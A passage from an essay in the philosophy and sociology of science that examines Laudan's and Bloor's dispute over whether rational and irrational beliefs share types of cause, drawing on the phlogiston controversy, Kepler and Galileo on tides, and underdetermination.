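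The criticism is telling because Freedman accepts much of Bloor's philosophy, including the claims that standards of rationality come from human social life, as table manners do, and that other societies might have had different ones. But people who have absorbed a standard still use it to sort their beliefs, and sometimes they hold a belief only because it meets the standard. An explanation of such a belief that leaves out the standard misses the decisive cause. The social origin of standards therefore does not imply that rational and irrational beliefs have the same types of cause, although Bloor, Barnes and many of their critics have assumed that it does.

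Close description is a problem for Laudan too, as another of Freedman's examples shows. Someone gets out of bed, glances at the window and believes there is a bird on the sill. The next day she recalls that she was wide awake, the light was good, nothing blocked her view and she heard the bird chirp, so she concludes that there was indeed a bird. Perception is enough to explain her first belief, but to explain the considered belief we also have to mention her standards for reliable observation.

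Freedman regards both beliefs as rational. If they are, a classification fine enough to separate Anna from Paul also puts two rational beliefs about the same bird into different types. Laudan can avoid this by saying the belief formed at the window was not rational, since no reasoning led to it, but few people would call it irrational to believe in a bird one can plainly see. The difference between reasoned and unreasoned beliefs is real, but it isn't the same as the difference between beliefs people ought to hold and beliefs they ought not to.

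At the broadest level, symmetry is the claim that all beliefs arise from natural processes in people who live in societies. Laudan can accept this, since he never thought that reason acts from outside nature. At the finest level, no two beliefs have quite the same causes, and Bloor never claimed otherwise. They disagree at the level in between, about whether the causes that sociologists usually study, such as training, authority and institutions, help to explain rational beliefs as well as irrational ones. They do in Anna's case, since she could not have read the surveys without the professor's training.

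Iseda draws a different lesson from the phrase. Things have to be of the same type to be usefully compared, but a grower who compares apples only with apples still wants to tell the good ones from the bad. Iseda wants sociologists to do the same with reasoning. If one country had far less crime than its neighbours, sociologists would treat it as special and look for the social arrangements that kept crime low. Scientific communities are unusually good at predicting and controlling new phenomena, and Iseda thinks sociologists should look for the norms and procedures that make them so. Iseda's proposal agrees with Laudan that rational and irrational beliefs differ in an important way, but it has sociologists help to explain the difference. Laudan's rule does not allow them to do this when a belief's merits already explain why people hold it.

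### The later exchanges

Laudan answered Bloor's reply in "More on Bloor" in 1982. Lõhkivi lists it, along with Laudan's 1981 paper, among the works that assume a rational account of scientific knowledge excludes anything social. On that reading, Laudan still held the premise that the case of Anna puts in doubt.

When Laudan reprinted the 1981 paper in 1996, he added an appendix, which Feher quotes. In it he called Bloor's response instructive "in a number of ways" but said that his original uneasiness about the programme persisted. He also equated rational beliefs with "deliberative" ones and irrational beliefs with "nondeliberative" ones, so his argument against rational symmetry still rested on the difference between beliefs that people reason their way to and beliefs that they do not.

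Other critics have accused the strong programme of holding that all beliefs are equally valid, which Bloor denies. In Briatte's interview, he called the charge "a fantasy construction in the minds of the critics", who had misread his call for equal curiosity. Someone can explain all beliefs in the same way without thinking them equally valid. A doctor who studies why some patients recover from pneumonia and others die will look at age, immunity and treatment in both groups, without thinking that recovery and death are equally good.

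Bloor's denial is clearest for beliefs within one community. In the interview he also rejects "anything goes" relativism and says that scientific theories get some things right to a better approximation than others. He is less clear about how to rank the standards of different communities. In a passage that Freedman quotes from their 1982 paper, he and Barnes see no sense in calling a standard "really rational as distinct from merely locally accepted as such". Bloor can therefore say that Paul reasoned badly by the standards of geologists. To say that those standards are better than those of a community that settles such questions by consulting an oracle, he must judge by standards that some community already accepts.

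Laudan's argument against rational symmetry concerns only what causes beliefs, so it does not depend on the accusation of equal validity. It would be just as strong against someone who ranked every community's standards with complete confidence.

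## What makes a belief rational

Rational symmetry is the claim that rational and irrational beliefs have the same types of cause. Laudan's argument against it depends on what he means by a rational belief, and he has used two standards. In 1977 he asked whether the thinker was in fact rational, whatever the thinker believed about it. In 1981 he asked whether the believer could give reasons for the belief and show that the reasons came before the belief.

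A belief can be rational by one standard and irrational by the other. Tom expected rain on his birthday because it had rained on two earlier ones. Two wet birthdays are hardly any evidence about a third, so his belief was irrational by the 1977 standard, even if he thought it sensible. But Tom can give his reason, and he had it before he formed the belief, so the belief was rational by the 1981 standard. Laudan's rule therefore permits a sociologist to investigate whether Tom comes from a superstitious family only if the 1977 standard is used.

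A belief can also be rational by Laudan's 1977 wording and irrational by his 1981 standard. Paul, the geology student who believed in moving continents because he wanted a place in his professor's group, accepted a theory for which geologists had good evidence. Laudan wrote in 1977 that we need not look into the causes when a thinker does what it is rational to do. Read literally, this covers Paul, although the arationality assumption does not, because the theory's merits do not explain why he accepted it. By the 1981 standard his belief is irrational, since he did not reason his way to it from any evidence.

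Most philosophers would accept part of Laudan's 1981 standard, which requires only that the reasons for a belief came before it. According to *Rationality and Judgment* (2002), most contemporary theorists agree that a rational belief has to rest on reasons, but they have not settled what else it needs. The paper discusses a more demanding standard, which the philosopher Harold Brown calls the classical model. On this model, the same evidence must make the belief rational for everyone, the belief must follow necessarily from the evidence, and the reasoning must follow rules.

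That requirement excludes some rationalisations, the reasons people make up for what they already believe, but not all. Newton-Smith imagines a slave owner who justifies slavery by his belief that black people are less intelligent than white people. He accepts this on much weaker evidence than he would demand for the claim that one breed of horse is less intelligent than another. The belief is also hard to reconcile with his religious view that God created all men equal in potential. Newton-Smith concludes that the slave owner holds the belief partly because it serves his interest in cheap labour.

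If the slave owner had come across this evidence as a boy, long before he formed the belief, he would meet the 1981 standard even though the evidence did not convince him. To exclude him, Laudan has to require that the reasons caused the belief, not just that they preceded it. His argument against rational symmetry is about causes, so it needs this stricter requirement anyway.

### Bloor's charge of a shifting definition

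In his 1981 reply, in a passage that Feher quotes, Bloor accused Laudan of changing his definition of rationality partway through his argument. According to Bloor, rationality "begins as a descriptive concept, but finishes as an evaluative one", and changes from a property of individuals into a property of groups.

A belief is rational in the descriptive sense if someone reasoned their way to it, and in the evaluative sense if they reasoned well. Laudan's argument against rational symmetry relies on the descriptive sense, because people who reasoned and people who did not differ in what caused their beliefs. But the arationality assumption relies on the evaluative sense, because it exempts beliefs from sociological explanation because of their merits. Even if reasoned and unreasoned beliefs have different types of cause, it doesn't follow that well-reasoned and badly reasoned beliefs do.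 Ruth and Tom, for example, both inferred the weather from what they took to be evidence, she from her forecast and he from his birthdays.

Bad reasoning is common enough for this to matter. Feher, in her chapter of the volume by Hronszky and colleagues, cites psychologists who found that ordinary people make serious and systematic errors in deductive and probabilistic reasoning. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen replied in 1981 that such errors show only that people perform badly, not that they lack the ability to reason. On either view, people who think about a problem and get it wrong are rational in the descriptive sense but irrational in the evaluative sense.

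Laudan could try to close the gap by treating good reasoning as its own type of cause. When a shopkeeper adds up a bill correctly, we explain the total by the prices and the rules of addition. When the total is wrong, we also look for a slip, such as a forgotten carry. The two explanations differ, but the second still includes most of the arithmetic, and the slip need not involve anything social.

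He could also say that his account was descriptive, since he calls the theory in his 1977 book "in the first instance, a descriptive model" of how scientists change their theories. But describing how scientists chose does not show that they chose well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a general problem for philosophers who base a theory of rationality on history, because it is unclear how to get from what scientists did to what they ought to do.

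Bloor found a similar change of definition in Lakatos. According to his account in the volume by Hronszky and colleagues, Lakatos first held that rational scientists leave a degenerating research programme, one that no longer predicts new facts, for a progressing rival. Critics asked when scientists had to leave, and Lakatos could not say. He then allowed them to stay, provided they did not deceive themselves about the programme's problems. Tuchańska, in *British Discussion of the Explanation of Science*, similarly describes the resulting definition of rationality as a mixture of a critical attitude and intellectual honesty, which concerns how scientists act rather than what they do.

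In 1796 the chemist Joseph Priestley was almost alone in still defending the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly give off. Bloor argues that Priestley was irrational by Lakatos's original definition but not by the new one. Lakatos assigned irrational conduct to external history, so a sociologist could explain Priestley's persistence under the original definition but not under the new one, although nothing about Priestley had changed.

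### From individuals to groups

The other half of Bloor's charge matters because reasons cause beliefs in particular people. A theory may be the most reasonable one for a community to accept, even if some members accept it for other reasons, as Paul did. Passages that Feher quotes from Laudan's paper fit the charge. Laudan's definition is about the reasons an individual "agent" can give, but soon afterwards he writes about how scientific rationality evolves and what whole cultures count as good reasons.

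Laudan had reason to be interested in the group, since his 1977 book was about the progress of science. Koertge reports that Laudan wanted to avoid equating the rationality of science with the rationality of belief. But the arationality assumption is about why people hold beliefs, so applying it requires more than a judgment about science as a whole.

Newton-Smith sets out what a rational explanation of a whole community's change of theory would require:

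1. The scientists had the goal that the philosopher's account assigns to science.
2. On the evidence of the time, the new theory was better than the old one.
3. The scientists saw that it was better.
4. Seeing this led them to change.

Only the second condition is a verdict on the theories. The others are about what the scientists wanted, noticed and acted on.

Newton-Smith applies the same approach to scientists who did not change their minds. In the early 1800s Thomas Young proposed that light consists of waves, but most of his contemporaries kept to Newton's view that it consists of particles. Some writers have blamed hero-worship of Newton, or an anonymous attack on Young in the *Edinburgh Review*. Anyone who prefers a rational explanation must show that Young's theory was inferior on the evidence of the time, and that Newton's followers saw this. Perhaps some did, while others simply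 trusted Newton. The theory's inferiority would then explain the first group's beliefs but not the second's, even though both groups rejected the same theory at the same time.

### Seven virtues and seven planets

Feher, a philosopher at the Technical University of Budapest, argues that neither an easy nor a strict standard for reasons gives Laudan what he wants. She borrows Newton-Smith's example of someone living before Copernicus who believes that there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. Astronomers of the time also counted seven planets, including the sun and the moon, but by watching the sky.

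Newton-Smith adds that someone who infers the number of planets from the number of virtues may also think that God created a harmonious world in which human beings and the cosmos mirror each other. For someone who believes that, the number of virtues is evidence about the number of planets, even though the two seem unrelated.

Feher argues that Laudan must choose whether any reason makes a belief rational or only a good one does. If any reason does, almost every belief is rational, including those held for bad reasons. Alchemists cite the writings attributed to Hermes Trismegistus, creationists cite the Bible, and members of tribal societies cite their myths. Sociologists would then have almost nothing left to explain. If only good reasons count, a belief held for a bad reason is irrational, but that reason still explains it. Rational and irrational beliefs then have the same type of cause,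 namely reasons. Feher calls this a "strange mirror-image" of Bloor's symmetry principle.

Her claim about the easy standard is too strong. She guesses that nobody ever accepts a belief without a reason, though she leaves the question to psychologists. But people who see a bird on a windowsill believe it is there without reasoning about it. They also follow hunches and absorb beliefs in childhood that nobody argued for. Still, it would be strange if sociologists could study only beliefs like these and not alchemy or creationism, which the 1977 standard lets them explain.

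Laudan could reply to the strict standard that a bad reason explains a belief only once we know why the believer found it convincing. That is true of the person who counted virtues, who may have learned from priests that the world is a harmony. But it is also true of the astronomers, whose teachers told them which lights in the sky to call planets. Both explanations include a reason, a background belief that makes the reason look good, and a social source for that belief.

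Laudan also has to say what makes a reason good. Feher suggests that Laudan could count a belief as rational if it is correctly inferred from true premises. Laudan can hardly accept this, because Ptolemy's followers, whom he counts as rational, reasoned from the false premise that the earth stands still.

Newton-Smith counts a belief as rational if the person's reasons, given everything else they believed and had experienced, supported it better than they supported rejecting it or suspending judgement. The premises need not be true. The test depends on context, but it isn't subjective, because people can be wrong about what their reasons support. The slave owner fails the test, but the person who counted virtues can pass it, and Newton-Smith accepts that consequence. The person's reasoning then explains the belief, so the belief doesn't need a sociological explanation just because it is unscientific.

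This would be a serious problem for Laudan, because his rule could no longer separate astronomy from a well-developed number symbolism. Newton-Smith separates them by also requiring that the reasoning behind a scientifically rational belief was respectable by the scientific methods of the time. Tuchańska objects that Newton-Smith's idea of scientific rationality remains vague, because he ties it to progress towards the truth but gives no criteria for deciding which changes of theory contribute to that progress.

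### Kepler, Galileo and the tides

The methods of a period may be in dispute, as when Kepler and Galileo disagreed about the tides. Galileo thought the earth's motions cause them by making the seas slosh. In Feher's account, he vehemently rejected Kepler's appeal to the moon's attraction as an irrational, Hermetic belief, meaning one that belonged with magic.

Feher's objection depends on the later reversal in the standing of the two theories. But the causes of Kepler's belief could not change after he died in 1630. If a social explanation of his belief was correct in Galileo's time, it is still correct now. Laudan must either judge beliefs by the standards of their own time or give up the idea that a belief's status shows what type of cause it had.

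Judging beliefs by the standards of their time deals with the later reversal, but Kepler and Galileo were contemporaries and disagreed about what could count as a cause. Kepler was willing to explain the tides by an attraction that acts across empty space, and Galileo was not. By the 1981 standard both were rational, since both could give their reasons. By the 1977 standard a historian has to decide whether it was reasonable at the time to allow such an attraction before knowing whether a sociologist may ask why Kepler believed in it.

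### Deliberation and the "sociology of the rational"

In his 1996 appendix, Laudan calls rational beliefs "deliberative" and irrational ones "nondeliberative", which avoids much of this trouble. Whether someone deliberated is a fact about that person, which a historian can sometimes establish from letters, notebooks and drafts without judging how good the reasoning was.

The contrast also reflects a real difference in what caused the two beliefs. If Anna's magnetic surveys had shown something else, she would probably have reached another conclusion about the continents, while Paul would have gone on agreeing with his professor. If Laudan uses "rational" in this sense throughout, he still has a good argument against rational symmetry and avoids Bloor's charge of moving from description to evaluation.

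But the argument then gives no support to the arationality assumption, which is about the merits of beliefs. Kepler and Galileo both deliberated, but so did the person who inferred that there were seven planets because there are seven virtues. A rule that barred sociologists from explaining deliberated beliefs would apply to the beliefs of an alchemist who had studied old books for decades, but not to those of a pupil who unthinkingly believes what the chemistry teacher says.

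Laudan made a larger concession in the 1981 paper itself, with his "sociology of the rational", the study of why cultures count certain things as good reasons. Feher reads Laudan as recommending this study to Bloor as an alternative to the strong programme.

Even if such a study found that people's standards have social causes, Laudan would not have to concede that all standards are equally good. A culture might adopt a method because of how it trained its scholars, and that method could still be better than the one it replaced.

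How much Laudan concedes depends on how much of rationality varies between cultures. According to Feher, in the volume by Hronszky and colleagues, Laudan held in 1977 that some very general features of rationality are the same in every period and culture. One of these is that people should accept the research traditions that solve problems most effectively. If he is right, a sociology of the rational could explain the more specific standards that vary, but not the preference for solving problems.

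Feher doubts that there is such a constant aim. She argues that Aristotelian scientists wanted to know how nature works when nobody interferes with it. Experiments interfere, so these scientists had good reason to avoid them. A sociologist could then ask why their society had that aim and later ones did not. Feher also points out that Laudan could not show without circular reasoning that his model cases from early science were rational. He called this "entirely a matter of faith", so those cases are weak evidence that one standard applies to all periods.

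A dispute about physics suggests what a sociology of the rational might look like. Iseda describes sociologist Harry Collins's study of the physicists who rejected Joseph Weber's 1969 claim to have detected gravitational waves. Allan Franklin objected that the physicists had good scientific reasons. Others had failed to replicate the result, even when they used Weber's kind of data analysis, and Weber admitted an error in his own analysis. Collins answered that he had never called the physicists unreasonable, but that "'reasonableness' is a social category". Both men could be right, since the failed replications may have convinced the physicists, and their community may have taught them to take such failures seriously.

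But a standard that everyone shares cannot by itself explain why people disagree. If Ruth and Tom had gone to the same school, the school alone would not explain why she trusted the forecast and he trusted his birthdays. A sociologist who explains a shared standard therefore helps explain every belief in the dispute, but not why one person holds a belief that another rejects.

Kepler and Galileo judged attraction by different standards. Explaining where each man got his idea of an acceptable cause would help to explain why Kepler believed that the moon moves the seas and Galileo did not. Under Laudan's concession, sociologists can help to explain a belief in a case like this, which his rule might otherwise have ruled out, unless he can show that each man also adopted his standard for good reasons.

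## Bloor's argument from disputes in which both sides have reasons

Bloor's main argument against Laudan, in his chapter of the volume by Hronszky and colleagues, is based on disputes in which both sides have reasons, as Kepler and Galileo did for their views about the tides. Bloor groups Mannheim, Lakatos and Laudan as "rationalists", who explain rational beliefs by reason and leave only irrational ones to sociologists. He argues that this scheme fails when both sides of a dispute are rational. He begins with a comparison to the writing of church history.

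### Orthodoxy and heresy

Ferdinand Christian Baur (1792–1860) led a group of theologians at Tübingen who examined the Bible as they would any other historical document. He looked for the "tendency" of each text, meaning the purpose and interest behind it. Baur thought the early church contained one party that followed Paul and another that followed Peter, and that Christian doctrine grew out of their rivalry and compromises. The letters that bear Paul's name differ in tendency, which convinced Baur that several people had written them. He accepted only Romans, Galatians and the two letters to the Corinthians as authentic.

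In their histories of the church, Baur's opponents, whom he called supernaturalists, explained correct doctrine by divine inspiration and heresy by ambition, ignorance or sin. Bloor thinks rationalists divide the history of science in the same way, with reason in place of God and irrationality in place of heresy. To make the point, he rewrites Laudan's remark that we need not look into the causes of a rational action. In Bloor's version, we need not ask why a Christian believes what is orthodox, but if he believes a heresy, we need a further explanation, "even if he believes it to be orthodox".

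The comparison shows that a historian can't defend the two-part scheme just by pointing out that one side was right. Someone may be certain that the orthodox party was right and still want to know who taught its members and what they stood to gain. Baur didn't deny that divine forces had shaped Christian doctrine, only that they differed in kind from the power behind all other human and natural events. Sociologists can likewise accept that scientists reason, and deny only that reasoning explains one side and social causes explain the other.

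The comparison suggests, but does not show, that rationalists make the supernaturalists' mistake. Historians cannot detect divine inspiration apart from the doctrine it supposedly explains, but they can often detect reasoning. They may learn from a notebook, for example, that a chemist changed his mind on the day an experiment failed. Supernaturalists also sort beliefs by whether they are correct, which Laudan does not do. He can explain the false beliefs of Ptolemy's followers rationally, whereas supernaturalists cannot explain a heresy by saying that God led the heretics into an honest error. The comparison fits a historian who explains true beliefs by reason and false ones by social causes better than it fits Laudan.

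Bloor admits that the analogy is imperfect, but the only flaw he mentions is that he has played down Baur's debt to Hegel's philosophy. He also reports that Baur's critics asked why theological controversies ever end if no divine reality impresses itself on the people involved. Bloor thinks that rationalists who appeal to reality in the same way are just as mystical. But at least part of the reason scientific controversies end is ordinary, since scientists can do another experiment and the result may change minds on both sides.

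### Three verdicts on a dispute

Suppose that two groups of scientists disagree and a rationalist historian wants to explain why. Bloor considers three verdicts that the historian might reach:

- Only one side was rational. Reason explains that side's beliefs, and social causes explain the other's.
- Both sides were irrational. Sociologists explain the whole dispute.
- Both sides were rational. Reason then cannot explain why they disagreed, because both sides had it. Some other factor must explain the difference.

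Rationalists can accept that both sides were irrational in a few disputes, but if they said this of many, they would have to concede that most of the history of science was irrational. So they usually have to say that only one side was rational, and for that they need a criterion that separates the two sides.

Bloor argues that the obvious criteria fail. Evidence cannot prove a theory true, and scientists can usually rescue a theory from a false prediction by changing some other assumption. According to the phlogiston theory, for example, a metal consists of phlogiston and a powdery substance called its calx, and heating the metal in air releases the phlogiston. The calx should then weigh less than the metal, but it weighs more. Some defenders answered that water enters the calx as the phlogiston leaves. If every observation that a theory implies counts as evidence for it, then the extra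 weight is evidence for this new version of the theory, even though it counted against the old one.

Lakatos tried to prevent this by giving more credit for predicting a new fact than for adjusting a theory to fit a known one. But he also allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme if they were honest about its problems, calling it "perfectly rational to play a risky game" (quoted by Tuchańska). With that allowance, his standard no longer reliably separated the two sides.

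### Priestley, Lavoisier and the composition of water

Priestley's defence of phlogiston shows why this change matters. His French rival Antoine Lavoisier held that metals are simple substances and that a calx is a metal combined with oxygen. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang retells the account of their dispute that Alan Musgrave, a follower of Lakatos, gave in 1976.

In 1783 Priestley believed that "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, was phlogiston itself. He predicted that a calx would turn back into metal if he heated it in this gas. He enclosed lead calx with the gas over water and heated the calx with a large burning lens. The calx became lead and the gas disappeared, as he had predicted. Lavoisier replied that the calx had lost oxygen, which had combined with the gas to form water. Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury, where he could see any water that formed,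 and found some. He then adopted the English chemist Henry Cavendish's revised theory that inflammable air is water combined with phlogiston. Musgrave argued that from then on the defenders of phlogiston only adjusted their theory to other people's discoveries, while Lavoisier's programme kept progressing.

If Musgrave is right about this, only Lavoisier was rational by Lakatos's original standard. Musgrave concluded that Priestley too "was always perfectly rational" by the revised standard. Bloor regards this as a retreat from saying that only one side was rational to saying that both were.

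Priestley's words mostly support Musgrave's conclusion. In *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston and the Decomposition of Water* (1796), he wrote from the United States that he knew of hardly anyone who still believed in phlogiston, apart from some friends in Birmingham. He had once argued for Lavoisier's view of water, but had changed his mind on reflection. He thought that someone in so small a minority should not write with confidence, and that he might have overlooked something that had convinced the others. He also conceded that nobody could determine the weight of phlogiston, though he added that nobody had weighed light or heat either. But he did not concede that his theory had stopped predicting new facts, which is the weakness that mattered most to Lakatos.

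The French chemists had passed steam over red-hot iron and collected inflammable air. The iron became heavier, so they concluded that it had taken oxygen from the water. Priestley answered that they had not recovered any oxygen from the heavier iron, which chemists called finery cinder. He thought the iron had lost phlogiston and absorbed water. The French had also made water by burning inflammable air in oxygen. Priestley objected that he knew of only one such experiment in which the water was free from acid, and that it had left 51 cubic inches of unexplained gas. When he exploded the two gases in a closed vessel, he obtained nitrous acid.

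Chang doubts that even Lakatos's original standard favours Lavoisier. Cavendish's theory also implied that water would form in Priestley's experiment with the lead calx. Lavoisier had expected inflammable air to produce an acid when it burned, not water, and had repeatedly tried to make one. He also predicted that chemists would extract oxygen from what is now called hydrochloric acid, which contains none.

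The philosopher Philip Kitcher disagrees, and argues that the evidence of the 1780s favoured Lavoisier. His main example is the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan, whose defence of phlogiston became so convoluted that he gave up the theory. Chang replies that Kitcher does not consider Cavendish's later theory, which avoided Kirwan's difficulties. Cavendish wrote in 1784 that experiments could hardly decide the question, and that phlogiston explained the phenomena at least as well as Lavoisier's theory. If Chang is right, a historian could find both sides rational in the 1780s without relying on Lakatos's weaker standard.

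Some rationalists set different standards for individuals and communities. Each scientist might do best to leave a failing programme, while the community benefits if a few stay with it in case it recovers. Bloor answers that if such hedging is rational, it is hard to see why it was rational for nearly every chemist to abandon phlogiston and for Priestley to remain almost alone. The question is then how many people should keep a theory, rather than when to abandon it. Chang's research weakens the example, though not the general point. He names 24 people who held on to phlogiston, hesitated between the theories or later rejected Lavoisier's system, so Priestley was less isolated than Bloor thought.

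### Different evidence and different assumptions

Even when both sides of a dispute are rational, their reasons can explain why they disagree. Suppose Ruth reads a forecast at breakfast that gives a 5 per cent chance of rain, and her neighbour reads one at noon that gives an 80 per cent chance. Both are rational, but they disagree because they have different evidence. Their particular reasons therefore explain the disagreement, even though the rationality they share does not.

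This reply to Bloor explains part of the dispute about water. Priestley had seen a dense vapour form in his glass vessel and turn a plant dye red, which showed that it was acid. But by 1796 he also knew the French results and discussed them at length. The remaining disagreement was largely about which results to trust and how to interpret them.

The two sides may also have started from different assumptions. Chang explains that in an older kind of chemistry, a "principle" was a substance that gave other substances a characteristic property, as phlogiston was thought to make things combustible or metallic. Other chemists were coming to think of all substances as building blocks whose total weight should be the same before and after a reaction. This gave them a stronger reason to object to a substance that nobody could weigh. The camps weren't cleanly divided, though, because Lavoisier still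 believed in some principles, including a substance of heat.

A rationalist can include such assumptions in the explanation and say that each chemist reasoned well from what he already believed. Bloor replies that the assumptions need explaining too. People judge new evidence partly by what their culture has taught them to find probable. Priestley offers some support for this when he calls his return to phlogiston a return to "the creed of the school in which I was educated", though he immediately doubts that he had been educated in any school.

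Trust is another possible source of the disagreement. Priestley pointed out that the French experiment on making water required apparatus so difficult and expensive that nobody could expect chemists to repeat it often. Most of them had to decide whether to believe the report. The word of competent witnesses is a good reason for a belief, but trusting it is also a social relation, which depends on reputations and institutions. Priestley told the French that "no man ought to surrender his own judgment to any mere authority". Kusch, in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, disputes Chang's reading of these events and gives testimony and trust an important place in his own account. If he is right, the same fact about a chemist could be both a reason for his belief and a social cause of it.

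Rationalists could answer that the chemists had good reasons for their assumptions and for trusting some witnesses more than others, and sometimes they did. But if Priestley and Lavoisier each reasoned well from assumptions learned from different teachers, that difference helps to explain why they disagreed. Bloor accepts that their reasons are also part of the explanation. Laudan's rule would bar sociologists from explaining either man's belief, even though their disagreement had a partly social cause.

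Laudan could avoid this result by denying that both men were rational. On his measure, one theory usually solves more problems, and it is then irrational to accept the other. His distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it would not make Priestley rational, because Priestley still accepted his theory and said that he had not seen sufficient reason to change his opinion. Laudan could say that Priestley gave some problems too much weight, and let a sociologist explain why, but he would then have to assume that each problem has a correct weight.

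### Natural reasoning and the weight of a prediction

Bloor compares learning from experience with eating. Everyone gets hungry, but hunger alone doesn't explain why people in one culture fast on certain days or avoid pork. He thinks everyone likewise has a natural tendency to generalize from experience, but communities have different conventions for doing so. Psychologists can study the natural tendency and sociologists can study the conventions. People reason with what their communities have taught them, so social causes are part of reasoning and don't only interfere with it. For example, a chemist who measures a gas relies on shared units, purification methods and ideas of how much error is acceptable.

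One of these conventions, according to Bloor, is the weight that scientists give to successful predictions compared with simplicity, generality and other merits. Suppose that two scientists agree about all the evidence and about how two theories score out of ten for prediction and generality, but weight these merits differently. Theory A scores 8 for prediction and 4 for generality, and theory B scores 3 for prediction and 8 for generality. The first scientist gives the two merits equal weight and prefers A by 6 points to 5.5. The second gives prediction a weight of 40 per cent and generality 60 per cent, and prefers B by 6 to 5.6.

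Musgrave recognised that two scientists could disagree in this way and both be rational. Bloor says that Priestley saw the attractions of Lavoisier's theory, but that other considerations outweighed them. He also points out that Lakatos eventually left it to "common sense" to decide when to abandon a failing programme. In Bloor's view, common sense here can only mean a collective decision, that is, a convention.

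The dispute between Bloor and Laudan therefore depends on whether there is a correct weight for each merit. If there is, at least one of the two scientists made a mistake, and Laudan can leave that mistake to sociologists. If there isn't, neither made a mistake, but something still has to explain why they gave the merits different weights. Most plausibly, a range of weights is reasonable. Reason can then explain why no competent chemist ignored experiments altogether, but not why one chemist gave predictions a little more weight than another.

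The further cause need not be social. Priestley may have trusted his experiments on the acid because he had done them himself, or because he was stubborn. Hesse points out, in her chapter of the volume by Hronszky and colleagues, that sociologists who find a gap in a rational explanation also have to claim that neither individual psychology nor historical accident fills it. Bloor's argument establishes that some further cause exists when equally informed and rational people disagree, but he needs historical evidence to show that it was social.

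For the dispute over phlogiston, that evidence is mixed. Chang finds that each side included chemists from a range of countries, generations, classes, professions and political camps, so none of these explains the division. He recommends studying individual chemists instead. His finding does not count against explaining a chemist's position by their teachers, their colleagues or the witnesses they trusted.

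Bloor also applies his argument to single concepts. He holds that a word's past uses never settle whether it applies to a new case, so each application is in principle open to negotiation. For example, the French chemist Antoine Fourcroy called finery cinder "iron partially oxygenated". Priestley disagreed because he thought partly oxygenated iron would go on to rust, and the cinder did not. Chemists had to decide whether ordinary rust was the right comparison. But they did not have to rely on convention alone, because Priestley also said that recovering oxygen from the cinder would count against his view.

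### Interests on both sides

Historians can easily find social causes on the losing side of a scientific dispute, because scientists who built their reputations on an old theory have an interest in keeping it. Bloor points out that the people who propose a new theory also have reputations at stake, and that someone usually gains when a theory's fall harms someone else. The same is true of disciplines. When chemists and biologists proposed rival theories of fermentation, each discipline could gain or lose fermentation as a subject.

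Bloor applies this to Lavoisier, whom he describes as skilled in the "nasty micro-politics of French science". Chang likewise reports that Lavoisier and his colleagues ran a well-coordinated campaign. They introduced new names for substances, controlled positions in the Paris academy of sciences, and had a new journal, *Annales de chimie*. A historian who mentions Priestley's reputation but not this campaign gives a one-sided account, whichever theory was better.

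Showing that each side had an interest doesn't show that either interest caused a belief. Kirwan had an obvious interest in rejecting Lavoisier's theory, because he had written a long book against it, but he accepted it. Priestley had been willing to change his mind about water. Opposing interests may explain why the leaders of each side held firm, but they don't explain why most chemists with no great stake in the outcome moved towards Lavoisier. Chang thinks the campaign alone cannot explain this either, because chemists who had other reasons to resist it did resist it. Phlogiston also failed to recover after the French government executed Lavoisier in 1794 and his group slowly broke up. Chang attributes this to the spread of the building-block view of substances.

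Bloor uses "interests" to mean more than career interests. One of his examples is a long disagreement between botanists who work with dried specimens and botanists who work in laboratories over how to define a plant species. A definition that suits one kind of work may not suit the other. Such an interest is also a reason to prefer a definition, so it does not compete with a rational explanation. Bloor thinks interests help to shape the shared concepts and methods that scientists use to describe nature, and he denies that scientists attend to interests instead of nature.

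### The equivalence postulate

Barnes and Bloor claimed in 1982 that all beliefs are on a par in the causes of their credibility. In the passage that Futurebased quotes, they call this claim the "equivalence postulate". A belief is credible in this sense when people find it convincing, whether or not it is true, so someone can accept the postulate and still think that Lavoisier was right about water and Priestley was wrong.

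On a weak reading of the postulate, the credibility of every belief has causes that someone could investigate. Laudan can agree, since he thinks that reasoning is a cause. On a strong reading, the same types of cause make all beliefs credible. Barnes and Bloor seem to intend the strong reading, because they deny that rational and irrational beliefs "fall into two different natural kinds" (a phrase Freedman quotes).

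The dispute between Priestley and Lavoisier supports the strong reading for disputes in which both sides have reasons. Both men did experiments, reasoned about the results, started from assumptions others had taught them and had reputations to protect. But the postulate covers all beliefs, including those of people like Paul, the geology student who never looked at the evidence. Priestley and Lavoisier's both having reasoned is no reason to think that the same types of cause produced Paul's beliefs and those of Anna, who did look at the evidence.

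The argument also starts from disagreement, so it does not apply to beliefs that everyone shares. Bloor allows for beliefs that depend little on society when he writes that the force of reason is the force of society "where it is not animal instinct". A child who has touched a hot stove needs no convention to expect that touching it again will hurt. For such a belief, the postulate may be true only on the weak reading, which Laudan accepts.

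## Whether incomplete evidence leaves room for social causes

Bloor's argument from disputes in which both sides have reasons applies only where people disagree. A second argument for social causes also applies to theories that everyone accepts. It starts from underdetermination, the thesis that the available evidence alone does not determine which theory to accept.

### One failed prediction, several suspects

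In the first half of the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that the theory did not predict the planet's path on its own. Astronomers also had to assume that the solar system had only seven planets and that their observations were accurate. The failed prediction showed that the theory or at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but not which. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

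Mercury's orbit did not fit the predictions either, and astronomers again proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun, but there is no such planet. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and nobody had a satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem for physics in the early twentieth century, and in 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge. Quine held that people can keep any statement "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. An astronomer could even have kept the original prediction for Uranus by dismissing the observations as hallucinations.

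Evidence can also leave a choice open when no prediction has failed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone spends $10 on both apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but the shopper could have bought one, two, three or four and spent the rest on apples.

### Hesse's "short step"

Hesse argued in 1980 that if logic and observation do not settle which theory to accept, scientists must also use other criteria, such as simplicity. Different groups and periods have used different criteria. She thought it "only a short step" to say that social factors explain why scientists adopt the criteria they do. On this view, a sociologist could ask why astronomers found it more sensible to propose another planet than to change Newton's law, and might find that the reason was how they had learned astronomy.

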